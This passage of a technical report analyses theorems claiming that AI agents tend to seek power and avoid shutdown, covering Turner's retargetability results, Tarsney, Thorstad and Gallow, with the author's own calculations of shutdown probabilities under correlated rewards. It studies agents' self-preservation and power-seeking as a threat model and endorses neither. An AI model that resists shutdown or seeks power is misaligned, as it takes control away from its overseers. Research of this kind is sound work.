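The condition need not hold everywhere. In the grid with coordinates, the natural symmetry swaps (0, 1) with (1, 0) and leaves the other squares alone. It fails to commute at (2, 1), which stays in place while its features become (1, 2), but this doesn't matter because only the square at (0, 1) needs a copy on the other side. The grid with signed coordinates fails for a different reason. Its map has a perfect mirror symmetry, which pairs (−1, 0) with (1, 0) and (−1, −1) with (1, 1), but the matching operation on the features is a change of sign, which no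 reordering of two weights can produce.

The grids suggest that applying the theorems to realistic objectives is harder than Turner thought. Features such as shapes are interchangeable labels that the environment treats much alike, but the can-collecting robot's features are not interchangeable. The robot can collect many cans on one battery charge, whereas each rescue takes someone's time and interrupts the collecting. Unless some symmetry of the building turns plans that produce cans into plans that produce rescues, swapping the two weights proves nothing about what the robot will do.

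### Which objectives count as plausible

So far every ordering of the weights has counted as a possible objective. The most general version of the result instead allows any set Θ of objectives that designers might plausibly use, provided it meets a closure condition. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes, and let B be a larger set that contains *n* copies of A. If a plausible objective leads the agent to A rather than B, then swapping A with any of its *n* copies must turn that objective into another plausible one. As published in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, the theorem also requires that each swap redirect the agent to B and that no two swaps produce the same objective. Then, within any orbit, at least *n* times as many plausible objectives lead the agent to B as to A.

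In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six orders, and a fruit is the best in the other four. If designers would never rank the apple first, four orders remain, two with death first and two with the cherry first. If they also rule out one of the orders that put the cherry first, death is the best outcome in two of the remaining three.

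Overlap between the swaps can cause a similar problem. The same paper constructs a decision rule under which three of the six orders lead to death. Each of these three has two swaps that turn it into an order leading to fruit, but swaps from different death orders produce the same fruit orders. As a result, only three orders lead to fruit, and fruit does not get the two-to-one majority it would have if the swaps did not overlap.

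The closure condition restricts only the objectives that favour A, so a designer can add objectives that favour B without violating it. If no plausible objective favours A, the condition holds trivially because no objective needs to be permuted.

Turner's example from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and fight, is close to this trivial case. The reward is a weighted sum of the resources that the agent holds at the end of the game. Turner fixes the opponent's policy and the training procedure and considers how the result depends on the weights:

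| Weights | Expected result of training |
|---|---|
| All zero | Every game earns the same reward, so the network learns nothing and soon loses |
| All negative | The agent gets rid of its resources, collects no more, and is then indifferent to losing |
| At least one positive | The agent gathers as much as it can of a resource with a positive weight, which requires staying in the game |

These are informal predictions, not theorems or the results of training runs. Reordering the weights never changes how many are positive, so it never moves an objective from one row to another. The outcome depends on which signs designers would choose, so counting orderings doesn't help predict it.

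Even the prediction in the row for negative weights depends on the game. An agent that starts with a large stockpile might first build factories to spend it faster. An agent whose opponent can force resources on it might want to win the war before emptying its stores. Turner limits the prediction to StarCraft with its ordinary starting resources and a fixed opponent, where the agent can build a few units and stop.

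Restricting the set of objectives can also create a tendency. Suppose an agent chooses up or down twice. If it goes down first, it dies, and its second choice doesn't affect what it observes. If it goes up first, its second choice determines which of two things it observes. A utility function over action-observation histories can depend on both what the agent did and what it saw. Two of these histories begin with death and two with survival, so swapping utilities between them creates no tendency toward either. A utility function over observation histories ignores the actions, so it must give the two deaths the same utility. That leaves one history that ends in death and two that don't, which favors survival two to one. The swaps that kept the count even are no longer available, because they gave the two deaths different utilities.

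The same effect works in reverse for states. If a modeller adds a log of past actions to each state, dead agents with different logs occupy different states, each with its own reward. Over a fixed number of steps, the advantage of survival then disappears, although the agent's real abilities have not changed.

### From features to network weights

The derivation under this heading is the author's own, apart from the published facts about network symmetries that it uses. Suppose that a neural network with one hidden layer computes the reward:

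R(s) = a₁h₁(s) + a₂h₂(s) + … + aₘhₘ(s), with hⱼ(s) = σ(wⱼ · x(s) + bⱼ).

Here x(s) is the input that describes the state, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and each hⱼ is the output of one hidden unit. If we hold the hidden layer fixed, this is a reward built from features, with the hidden units as the features and the last layer's weights a₁, …, aₘ as α. One might then try to apply the theorems by permuting those weights.

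Permuting them does not necessarily permute the rewards of states. Suppose there are two hidden units, which output 0.9 and 0.1 in the robot's Lab, 0.6 and 0.3 in its Store, and 0.2 and 0.2 when it is Off. Then the rewards are as follows.

| Last-layer weights | Lab | Store | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2, 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| −1, −2 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| −2, −1 | −1.9 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

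The rewards for weights 2 and 1 are not a rearrangement of the rewards for weights 1 and 2. With negative weights, Off has the highest reward in both orders, so the entire orbit of last-layer weights favours shutdown. The theorem about states remains true. If we could assign the rewards −1.1, −1.2 and −0.6 to the states in any order, a room would get the highest reward in two thirds of the arrangements. But reordering the last layer's weights never produces those arrangements. It would if the hidden units satisfied the commuting condition, but nothing about ordinary training leads them to satisfy it.

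One could instead reorder whole hidden units, keeping each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together. This changes only the order in which the network adds up the terms. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries, which leave the network's function unchanged for every input. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, and all of them compute the same reward, so they all favour the same outcome as the original network.

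Other symmetries give even more weight settings for the same reward. Zhao and colleagues list sign flips, which apply when σ is tanh, and rescalings, which apply when σ is ReLU. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the reward unchanged. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), the only symmetries of a standard layered network with generic weights that hold at every weight setting are the relabellings and those that come from the activation function. Any other shuffle of the weights can change the reward function, and the new rewards need not be the old ones in a different order. An orbit of network weights is therefore not an orbit of rewards, so we can't count goals by counting weight settings.

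Permuting the network's inputs is more promising. Suppose each state has its own input, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Swapping the weights on two of these inputs then swaps the rewards of the corresponding two states and changes nothing else. If we draw the input weights independently from one distribution, the resulting rewards are exchangeable, even though all states share the rest of the network. All the theorems about states apply to this distribution over rewards, at least until training on particular states breaks the symmetry.

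In these proofs, a neural network can behave like a table as long as its inputs carry no information about which states are similar. With ten yes-or-no inputs, permuting the input weights gives only the coarse swaps that involve hundreds of states. With camera input, permuting the weights shuffles the pixels, which turns a picture of the Lab into noise instead of a picture of the Store.

None of this contradicts the retargetability theorem, because in its applications to reinforcement learning the permuted parameters are the rewards or reward weights that a designer supplies for training, not the weights of the trained network.

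### Power without permutations

Some conclusions about power need no swap. One example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The reward adds a fixed positive weight for each item the player holds at the end. The player can finish with nothing or with a key by staying in the first room, and can also finish with a sword, or with both items, by exploring three more rooms. The paper argues that a capable learning algorithm stays only if the key is worth more than the sword, in which case swapping the two weights would make the player leave. An optimal player leaves without the swap, because a key and a sword together are worth more than a key alone for every choice of positive weights.

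In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) develops a theory of power that starts from comparisons of this kind. He uses finite decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events occur, and each path ends in one of at least three outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over the outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it can bring about, and it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

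Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that satisfies three assumptions. The distribution is symmetric, which is Tarsney's term for exchangeable. It is regular, meaning that it gives nonzero probability to every region with nonzero volume in the space of utility functions. It also gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

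Suppose one option gives the agent every lottery that another option does, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely to choose the option with more lotteries. The larger set contains the smaller one, so it is never worse, and when the two options tie, the agent picks at random. For each extra lottery, some utility function makes it strictly better than everything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar utility functions. By regularity, the agent has one of these utility functions with positive probability.

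The result is stronger if the smaller set lies entirely in the interior of the larger one, so that the agent can adjust any lottery in the smaller set slightly in every direction and stay within the larger set. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can then improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It therefore strictly prefers the larger set and chooses it with probability 1.

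Neither proof uses the symmetry assumption, so both avoid the difficulties with permuting features and network weights. The larger set is never worse under any utility function, however a network computes it. The interior result holds for every utility function that is not constant. Only the claim that the agent is strictly more likely to choose a merely larger set can fail for rewards built from features. Linear rewards with ten weights have zero volume in the space of all utility functions over 1,024 outcomes, so a distribution over them is not regular and might include no utility function that favours the extra lottery.

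Tarsney applies these results to survival. A dead agent can't affect anything, and a living agent could in principle produce the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival offers at least the same options. He calls this an idealisation, and it can fail for the robot at the Dock. If the Lab has no off switch, going there gives up the option of being Off, which the robot may value. If the Lab does have one, and a short delay does no harm, going there keeps every option open, and switching off at once can't be strictly better.

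The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney concedes that his first two proofs are elementary. But he points out that they also show an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to move to a position with strictly more power, in the interior sense.

The greater limitation is that real options are rarely nested, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also considers rankings that treat one set of lotteries as larger than a second if the first contains a permuted copy of the second. These rankings cover more cases, but their proofs again need the symmetry assumption. He then shows that no definition of power can rank every pair of options in a way that correctly predicts the choices of all random agents.

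His proof compares two options. Under the first, the agent eliminates one outcome and gets each of the others with equal probability. Under the second, it picks one outcome and makes it three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are:

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

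An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The bad or good outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, so both distributions are symmetric. They are not regular, but regular distributions can come as close to them as we like. So even when a distribution treats all outcomes alike, which option gives more power also depends on how the utilities of different outcomes are jointly distributed.

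Tarsney finds an important exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. His results are therefore more informative about an agent with a realistic chance of gaining that much power than about an agent with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other things it may want.

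## Calculations with rewards correlated across states

If the joint distribution of utilities can determine which option a random agent prefers, it helps to know how large the effect is. Tarsney leaves this calculation to future work because it requires a specific distribution, but we can calculate some examples using a very simple decision.

The robot again makes one irreversible choice between being Off and *n* surviving outcomes. Any exchangeable reward distribution without ties gives survival a probability of n/(n + 1), or 0.999 with 1,000 surviving outcomes. The calculations below use more structured distributions instead, and are original to this report unless a source is cited.

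### A factor shared by every outcome, or only by the survivors

Let each reward have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A simple way to correlate the rewards is to build each one from a shared draw Z and a separate draw Eᵢ:

Rᵢ = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ.

The correlation between any two rewards is then ρ. If Off's reward includes the same Z as the others, the rewards are exchangeable, so survival is still optimal with probability n/(n + 1), even when ρ = 0.99.

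The result changes if only the survivors share Z. For example, Z might be the net benefit of running the robot, which affects every room but not the robot's reward for being Off. Let Off's reward be an independent normal draw with variance 1, and let ρ be 0.9. Each survivor's reward is then 0.95 times the shared draw plus 0.32 times its own independent draw. The highest of 1,000 independent standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the best survivor gains about 0.32 × 3.24 = 1.02 from its own draw. The gap between Off's reward and the survivors' shared part has a standard deviation of √1.9 = 1.38. The gain of 1.02 is only 0.74 of these standard deviations, so the best survivor's reward exceeds Off's with probability 0.77.

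The general formula also allows Off's reward to have a correlation *q* with each survivor's reward:

P(survival) = average over M of Φ(M × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ − 2q))).

M is the highest of *n* independent standard normal draws, and Φ(x) is the probability that such a draw falls below x. When *q* equals ρ, the square root is 1 and the formula gives n/(n + 1). When *q* is 0, the probabilities of survival are:

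| Correlation among survivors | 10 survivors | 1,000 survivors | 1,000,000 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand surviving outcomes make survival about as likely as 29 independent ones would. At 0.9 the equivalent number is between three and four, and at 0.99 it is fewer than one and a half. Adding surviving outcomes always makes survival more likely, but very slowly, because the highest of *n* normal draws grows only like the square root of the logarithm of *n*. At a correlation of 0.9, it would take more than 10²³ surviving outcomes to make survival 99% likely, compared with 99 if the rewards were independent.

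The advantage of numbers shrinks when the survivors' rewards resemble each other more than they resemble Off's. A high correlation among the survivors does not by itself reduce it. If the survivors' rewards have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.8 with Off's, the square root is the same as for correlations of 0.5 and 0, and a thousand survivors again win with probability 0.97.

Even the lowest figures in the table are above one half. Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so 0.59 should also alarm anyone who takes these distributions as a serious guide to an agent's goals. But a figure near one half mostly reflects the symmetry of the assumptions, because under a normal distribution with mean 0, running the robot is as likely to lower the agent's reward as to raise it. Evidence about the sign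 of the shared factor would change the probability far more than another million survivors would.

### Rewards that are linear in random weights

The next case is a reward built from features, R(s) = feat(s) · α, where the weights α are random and isotropic rather than permuted. Isotropic means that every direction in weight space is equally likely, as it is for independent normal weights with equal variances.

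We can plot each outcome as a point whose coordinates are its features. The best outcome is then the point that lies farthest in the direction of α. The convex hull of the points is the smallest convex region that contains them all; in the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A point in the interior of the hull is never the farthest in any direction. For a corner of the hull, the directions in which it is the farthest form a region called its normal cone. Since all directions are equally likely,

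P(outcome is best) = share of all directions that lie in its normal cone.

With a single feature, the hull is a line segment and there are only two directions. If the feature is power consumption, which is 0 for Off and positive for every survivor, Off is at one end of the segment and shutdown is best half the time. If the feature is temperature, Off may be at 20 degrees while the survivors range from 5 to 60. Off is then inside the segment, so shutdown is never best. Neither result depends on the number of survivors.

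An interior Off corresponds in feature space to the interior case in Tarsney's theory, because some lottery over surviving outcomes has average features exactly equal to Off's, and the lottery can be adjusted to move that average in any direction.

For any number of features, shutdown is strictly best under at most half of the weight settings, as long as some survivor differs from Off in its features. This is because reversing the signs of all the weights turns the best outcome into the worst. The same limit applies to any distribution that gives each set of weights and its negative the same probability.

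With two features, the normal cone of a corner with angle θ (in radians) covers a share

1/2 − θ/(2π)

of all directions. For example, if Off is one corner of a square and the survivors include the other three corners, shutdown is best a quarter of the time. A further thousand survivors inside the square would make no difference.

Suppose all the survivors lie inside a disc of radius *r* whose centre is at a distance *D* from Off, with *D* greater than *r*. Lines from Off that just touch the disc make an angle of arcsin(r/D) with the line to its centre. The corner at Off is therefore at most twice that angle, which gives

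P(shutdown) ≥ 1/2 − arcsin(r/D)/π.

Shutdown is best at least a third of the time if *D* is twice *r*, and at least 47% of the time if *D* is ten times *r*. So when two features describe the outcomes, and the surviving outcomes are much more similar to each other than to Off, shutdown is often best no matter how many surviving outcomes there are.

The guarantee weakens as features are added. In higher dimensions the disc becomes a ball, and the guaranteed share is the proportion of directions whose cosine with the line from the ball's centre to Off exceeds *r*/*D*. When *D* is twice *r*, this share is 1/4 for three features and about 0.06 for ten. A random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given line, so the distance between Off and the survivors matters less than the differences among the survivors. These shares are minimums, and shutdown's share would fall to about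 0.06 only if there were enough survivors to nearly fill a ten-dimensional ball.

Features can also make shutdown optimal much less often than counting outcomes would suggest. Suppose Off has none of ten features, and each of ten surviving outcomes has exactly one. Off's reward is then always 0, so shutdown is best only if all ten weights are negative, which has probability 1/1,024. If the eleven rewards were exchangeable, the probability would be 1/11. Adding the other 1,013 combinations of features as surviving outcomes leaves the probability at 1/1,024, because their rewards are sums of the same ten weights and are therefore negative whenever all the weights are.

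If every outcome has a feature of its own, the reward is again a table. The points are then the corners of a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle, and each corner gets a share of 1/(n + 1). A reward with very few weights can give the same answer as a table, as in the ten-feature example with 1,024 outcomes, or a completely different one, depending on where the outcomes lie in feature space.

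### Rewards from a randomly initialised network

A neural network with random weights also defines a random reward function. If each state has its own input (a one-hot encoding), the rewards are exchangeable and survival is optimal with probability n/(n + 1).

For a wide network with one hidden layer, we can calculate what happens with other inputs. Let the hidden units be ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let all the weights be independent normal draws with mean 0, and leave out the biases. The reward is a sum of many independent contributions, one from each hidden unit, so the rewards of any set of states are jointly close to normal. For two inputs of equal length at an angle θ, a standard integral gives their correlation:

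correlation = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

One-hot inputs are orthogonal, so every pair of rewards has a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32. The rewards are therefore exchangeable but not independent.

Now suppose the inputs record a feature that the surviving states share. Each surviving state's input has a 3 in an entry for "running" and a 1 in an entry of its own. Off's input has √10 in a separate entry, so all the inputs have the same length. The cosine of the angle between two surviving states' inputs is 0.9, which the formula converts to a correlation of 0.91 between their rewards. Off's input is still at right angles to the others, so its reward has a correlation of 0.32 with theirs. With a thousand surviving states, the formula for P(survival) gives 0.81, down from 0.999.

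A linear function with random weights gives 0.77 for the same inputs, because its correlations are 0.9 and 0. In this example, the hidden layer affects the result much less than the "running" entry does. The two kinds of function can differ more when Off is in the interior of the hull, because random linear rewards then never favour shutdown, while a nonlinear network with biases can give an interior point the highest reward.

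These figures describe a network before training, so they don't establish which states a trained network would rate highly. They show that drawing a network at random is not a neutral way to choose a goal, because the result depends on how the states are encoded, just as it depended earlier on how the modeller divided them up.

### Priors for an agent that does not yet know its reward

Random networks have been used in zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent first learns about an environment without rewards and must then produce a good policy as soon as it is given a reward function. A prior, which is a probability distribution over the rewards that might come, helps the agent prepare. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) mentions earlier work that used random networks as the prior and remarks that it is unclear how sensitive performance is to that choice. It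 proposes several alternatives that assume as little as possible.

The white-noise prior makes the reward in each state an independent normal draw. Its probability density is proportional to

exp(−½ × average of R(s)²),

where the average runs over the states in the agent's training data. A state that makes up a share ρ(s) of the data therefore has a reward with variance 1/ρ(s). The rewards are identically distributed only if every state is equally common in the data.

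This detail can greatly affect how often shutdown is best. Suppose each of 1,000 survivors is equally common in the data and Off is 100 times rarer than any one of them. Off's reward then has ten times their standard deviation, so shutdown is best 37% of the time even though all the rewards are independent, compared with 0.1% if Off were as common as each survivor.

The sparse random goal-reaching prior picks one state s in proportion to how common it is in the data, gives it a reward of 1/ρ(s), and gives every other state 0. (The scaling keeps the average reward at 1, so values do not vanish when there are infinitely many states.) With the same data, Off is the goal only about once in 100,000 draws. Ollivier describes both priors as uninformative, yet their probabilities of shutdown differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

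The paper's "scattered" priors lie between these two. Sampling from one means picking several goal states and giving each a random weight, which may be negative. With normally distributed weights and suitable scaling, these priors approach white noise as the number of goal states grows.

The Dirichlet prior builds in correlation. Its density is proportional to

exp(−½ × [average of (R(s) − R(s′))² + c × average of R(s)²]),

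where *s* and *s′* are successive states in the data and *c* is a small positive constant. The first average penalises reward functions that change sharply from one step to the next, so states with frequent transitions between them tend to have similar rewards. The second is needed because a constant reward function would otherwise incur no penalty, however large the constant.

The effect on shutdown depends on which transitions the data contain. Suppose Off and 1,000 surviving states are equally common, the robot moves at random among the surviving states, the data contain no transitions into Off, and *c* is 0.1. The many transitions between surviving states keep their rewards close to one another. Nothing keeps Off's reward close to theirs, so its variance is about twenty times that of a surviving state's reward, and shutdown is best about 24% of the time. Frequent transitions between the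 surviving states and Off would have kept Off's reward close to theirs too.

### When the learner has fewer features than the reward

In the theorems about tables, the optimal agent responds to every entry in the table. A zero-shot learner usually has to compress the reward into a few numbers before choosing a policy. Ollivier works out what it should do when those numbers are the weights of a linear fit:

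z = (average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ)⁻¹ × average of R(s)φ(s).

Here φ(s) is a list of *d* features of the state *s*, and z contains the weights that make z · φ(s) the best least-squares approximation to the reward. This approximation is called the projection of the reward onto the features.

The learner follows the same policy for all rewards with the same z. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over those rewards equals its value under their average. The learner should therefore use the policy that is optimal for the average reward given z. Under the white-noise prior, that average is z · φ(s), because z carries no information about the part of the reward outside the span of the features. So a learner with *d* linear features that faces independent rewards should act as though the reward were its projection onto that span.

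The second step can fail for other priors. If the prior includes only rewards with a single goal state, and the learner's features distinguish every state, z can determine which state is the goal. The average reward given z is then the true reward, not its projection.

How much of an independent reward survives the projection is easy to calculate. With all |S| states weighted equally, the reward is a random vector with the same variance in each of |S| perpendicular directions. The projection keeps *d* of those directions, so on average it keeps

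d/|S|

of the variance. For ten features and 1,024 states, that is just under 1%.

The learner's behaviour therefore follows the calculations for linear rewards, even though the reward it receives is a table. For example, a learner with one feature might have to choose between Off and 1,000 survivors. If Off has the lowest value of the feature, the learner shuts down half the time, although Off has the highest reward in only 1 of 1,001 cases. If Off has an intermediate value, the learner never shuts down, even when Off has the highest reward. Neither result follows from a theorem about optimal policies for independent rewards.

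With several features, the weights in z are normally distributed but not isotropic in general, so one has to rescale the features to make them uncorrelated, with equal mean squares, before measuring the normal cones. This changes the angles but never moves an interior point to the edge of the hull.

A learner may also choose its own features. Ollivier shows that if the learner can reach any state directly, has one feature and has a Gaussian prior, the best feature is nonzero at only two states. The learner then compares the rewards of those two states and goes to the one with the higher reward. The paper treats this as a sign that Gaussian priors produce overly narrow features, and suggests mixing Gaussian priors with sparse priors.

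For the robot's single choice, the result depends on whether Off is one of the two states. With independent, identically distributed rewards, every pair is equally good. If training settles on a random pair, Off is in it with probability 2/(n + 1) and has the higher reward in half of those cases, so the robot again shuts down with probability 1/(n + 1). Under the Dirichlet prior in the example above, the best pair always includes Off, because its reward differs most from the others. The learner then shuts down half the time, compared with 24% for an agent that could use the whole reward.

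Each of these policies is optimal for some reward, so uncertainty about the rest of the reward does not make the learner hedge. Ollivier also considers penalising the variance of the learner's returns. Under white noise, this amounts to penalising policies that concentrate their visits in a few states. The penalty would apply equally to shutdown and to staying in one room forever, but only an agent that stays on can avoid it by moving around.

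### Dreamland with similar dreams

These calculations are relevant to Dreamland, the large shutdown region that Thorstad substitutes for a single Off state. Each state in Dreamland corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour going there.

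Thorstad uses this to pose a dilemma. If defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, we could easily remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value such similar states alike, they give up counting states.

Correlated rewards let us test the second reply. Suppose the agent chooses a final state from 1,000 in Dreamland and ten outside it, where it stays awake. The rewards of dream states are correlated with each other but not with those of awake states. The probability that the best state is in Dreamland is then:

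| Correlation among dream states | Awake states independent | Awake states equally correlated with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, Dreamland's advantage nearly disappears as its states become more alike. If they are identical, it does no better than a single Off state, which would win one time in eleven. So an agent could value all the dream states alike and still tend to avoid them. This makes Thorstad's second horn less damaging than it looks, provided that the differences among awake states matter to the agent and those among dream states do not.

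The argument depends on that condition rather than on the number of states, and the theorem gives no reason to think the condition holds. It is plausible for an agent that cares about what is in the rooms, since the imaginary flocks of sheep are all much alike. It is less plausible for an agent that cares mainly about whether it is awake. In the last column, which describes that agent, rewards are highly correlated within each group, and the choice is close to a coin flip although one group is a hundred times larger. Thorstad is right that the sizes of Dreamland and Off don't settle what an agent will do. We would also need to know which differences between states matter to it.

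### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* explicitly assumes independence. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random number to each way the world could turn out, representing how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers all have the same expected value, each is distributed symmetrically around it, and learning some of them gives no information about the others.

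Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. But if there are more than two acts, and the utilities of worlds are also normally distributed with equal variances, an act is more likely to be the best when it leaves less to chance. This is because an act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might bring about, and averages of many independent utilities vary less than single utilities do. Gallow assumes here that a world includes the act Sia performed, so no two acts can lead to the same world.

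This bias need not favour survival. Gallow notes that if Sia is novel and disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. Suppose shutdown leads to one world for certain, and each of two other acts leads to one of 100 equally likely worlds. The expected utilities of the other acts have a tenth of shutdown's standard deviation. Shutdown is then best 48% of the time, compared with 33% if all three acts were equally uncertain. With 1,000 such acts instead of two, shutdown is still best 37% of the time.

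Correlation removes most of this advantage. If the values of the 100 worlds that can follow the same act have a correlation of 0.9, averaging over them barely reduces the variance. Shutdown is then best 34% of the time against two alternatives and less than 1% against 1,000. Correlation among surviving outcomes made shutdown more likely in the earlier examples, but here it makes shutdown less likely because the similar outcomes are possible results of a single act, not separate options.

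Sequences of choices introduce a different bias. In Gallow's game *Take or Wait?*, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. She takes today's prize only if it beats every later one, so she will probably wait. If there are 1,000 later prizes and all the values are independent and identically distributed, she waits with probability 0.999. If the later prizes are similar, so that their values have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with today's, the probability falls to 0.77.

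Gallow denies that this preference for future choices amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play. This result assumes that the values she assigns to survival after one round, after two rounds and so on are unrelated. If Sia cares only about whether she ends up alive or dead, she takes the safe option at once when she prefers life and keeps playing when she prefers death. Under Gallow's symmetry assumption, each preference has probability one half.

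A reader of an online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that the paper's one-off decisions give Sia no way to improve her position for later. The reader proposed an environment with a million time steps, a thousand numbers describing the world at each step, and actions that gain resources or develop technology. Sia's utility function would come from a Gaussian process, a family of random functions that can give similar histories similar values. The reader expected most agents with such utility functions to gather resources early and use them later. Responding to criticism of the draft, Gallow said that objections should target the probability distribution over desires, and asked which distribution to use instead.

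The reader's prediction does not depend much on the answer if Sia can acquire resources and technology without giving anything up. She could then do everything she could do without them and more, so her options would be nested, and Tarsney's results for nested options require neither independence nor symmetry. If acquiring resources and technology takes time or closes off other histories that Sia might value, the options are no longer nested, and the prediction again depends on how the values of those histories are correlated.

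## Analyses of learning algorithms with shared parameters

Most of the results so far concern agents that choose the best available option. A trained network may not do so, either because it never discovered that option or because its parameters cannot express it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* does not assume optimal choice. It treats the whole decision procedure, including any training, as a function from parameters to outcome probabilities, and examines how permuting the parameters changes those probabilities.

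### The retargetability theorem

Let θ be the parameters that a designer sets, such as the reward of each state or the weight of each feature. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure, run with θ, leads to an outcome in the set A, and define f(B | θ) in the same way. We say θ favours A if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), and B if the reverse holds. Θ is the set of parameters that count as possible, and an orbit includes only members of Θ.

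The procedure is *n*-retargetable from A to B if every orbit has permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for each member θ that favours A:

1. φᵢ·θ favours B, for every *i*.
2. φᵢ·θ belongs to Θ, for every *i*.
3. If *i* and *j* differ, φᵢ·θ does not equal φⱼ·θ′ for any member θ′ that favours A.

Theorem 3.6, the general form of the earlier result about plausible objectives, states that every orbit of such a procedure satisfies

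(number of members that favour B) ≥ n × (number of members that favour A).

The proof extends the earlier counting argument for a robot with *n* rooms. Let S be the set of orbit members that favour A. Each permutation φᵢ turns S into a set φᵢ·S of the same size. The first two conditions ensure that every member of these *n* sets belongs to the orbit and favours B, and the third ensures that no two of the sets overlap. Therefore, at least *n* times as many members of the orbit favour B as favour A.

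The earlier Pac-Man example, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, shows how the conditions work. The first column below lists the two orders that favour death, and the other columns show the result of applying each swap to them.

| Death, cherry, apple | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 (cherry wins) | 0, 5, 10 (apple wins) |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 (cherry wins) | 5, 0, 10 (apple wins) |

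The swaps produce four different orders, all of which favour a fruit, so the procedure is 2-retargetable from death to fruit.

Since the proof never mentions optimality, other decision rules can satisfy the theorem too. A Boltzmann-rational player, for example, picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a constant called the temperature. For the same six orders, the results are:

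| Rule | Orders that favour death | Ties | Orders that favour a fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Boltzmann-rational, temperature 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Pick at random among all outcomes | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Always die | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule is not retargetable. The others treat outcomes differently only if their utilities differ, so relabelling the outcomes and the utilities in the same way leaves the decision unchanged:

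f(φ·A | φ·u) = f(A | u).

Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule with this property has the tendency, provided the environment contains suitable copies of the smaller set of options. But a network trained on camera images generally lacks the property. Swapping the rewards of the Lab and the Store doesn't change their images, and the network may learn to go to one more easily than to the other.

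The learning algorithm that Turner and Tadepalli prove to be retargetable is in fact a table. It tries five actions over 100 trials, keeps one value estimate per action, and explores at random on a fraction ε of the trials. Each action always gives the same reward, and one try is enough to learn it. If one action is better than the rest, the algorithm settles on it with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰.

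This bound is 0.92 when ε is 0.1, so moving the highest reward to a different action usually redirects the algorithm. The paper concludes that the algorithm is 4-retargetable from any one action to the other four. If ε is less than about 0.028, the bound falls below one half and no longer supports that conclusion.

### Exploration in Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, which it analyzes using both proofs and informal arguments. The player acts for 1,000 steps, the reward depends only on the final screen, and the question is whether the player ever leaves the first room.

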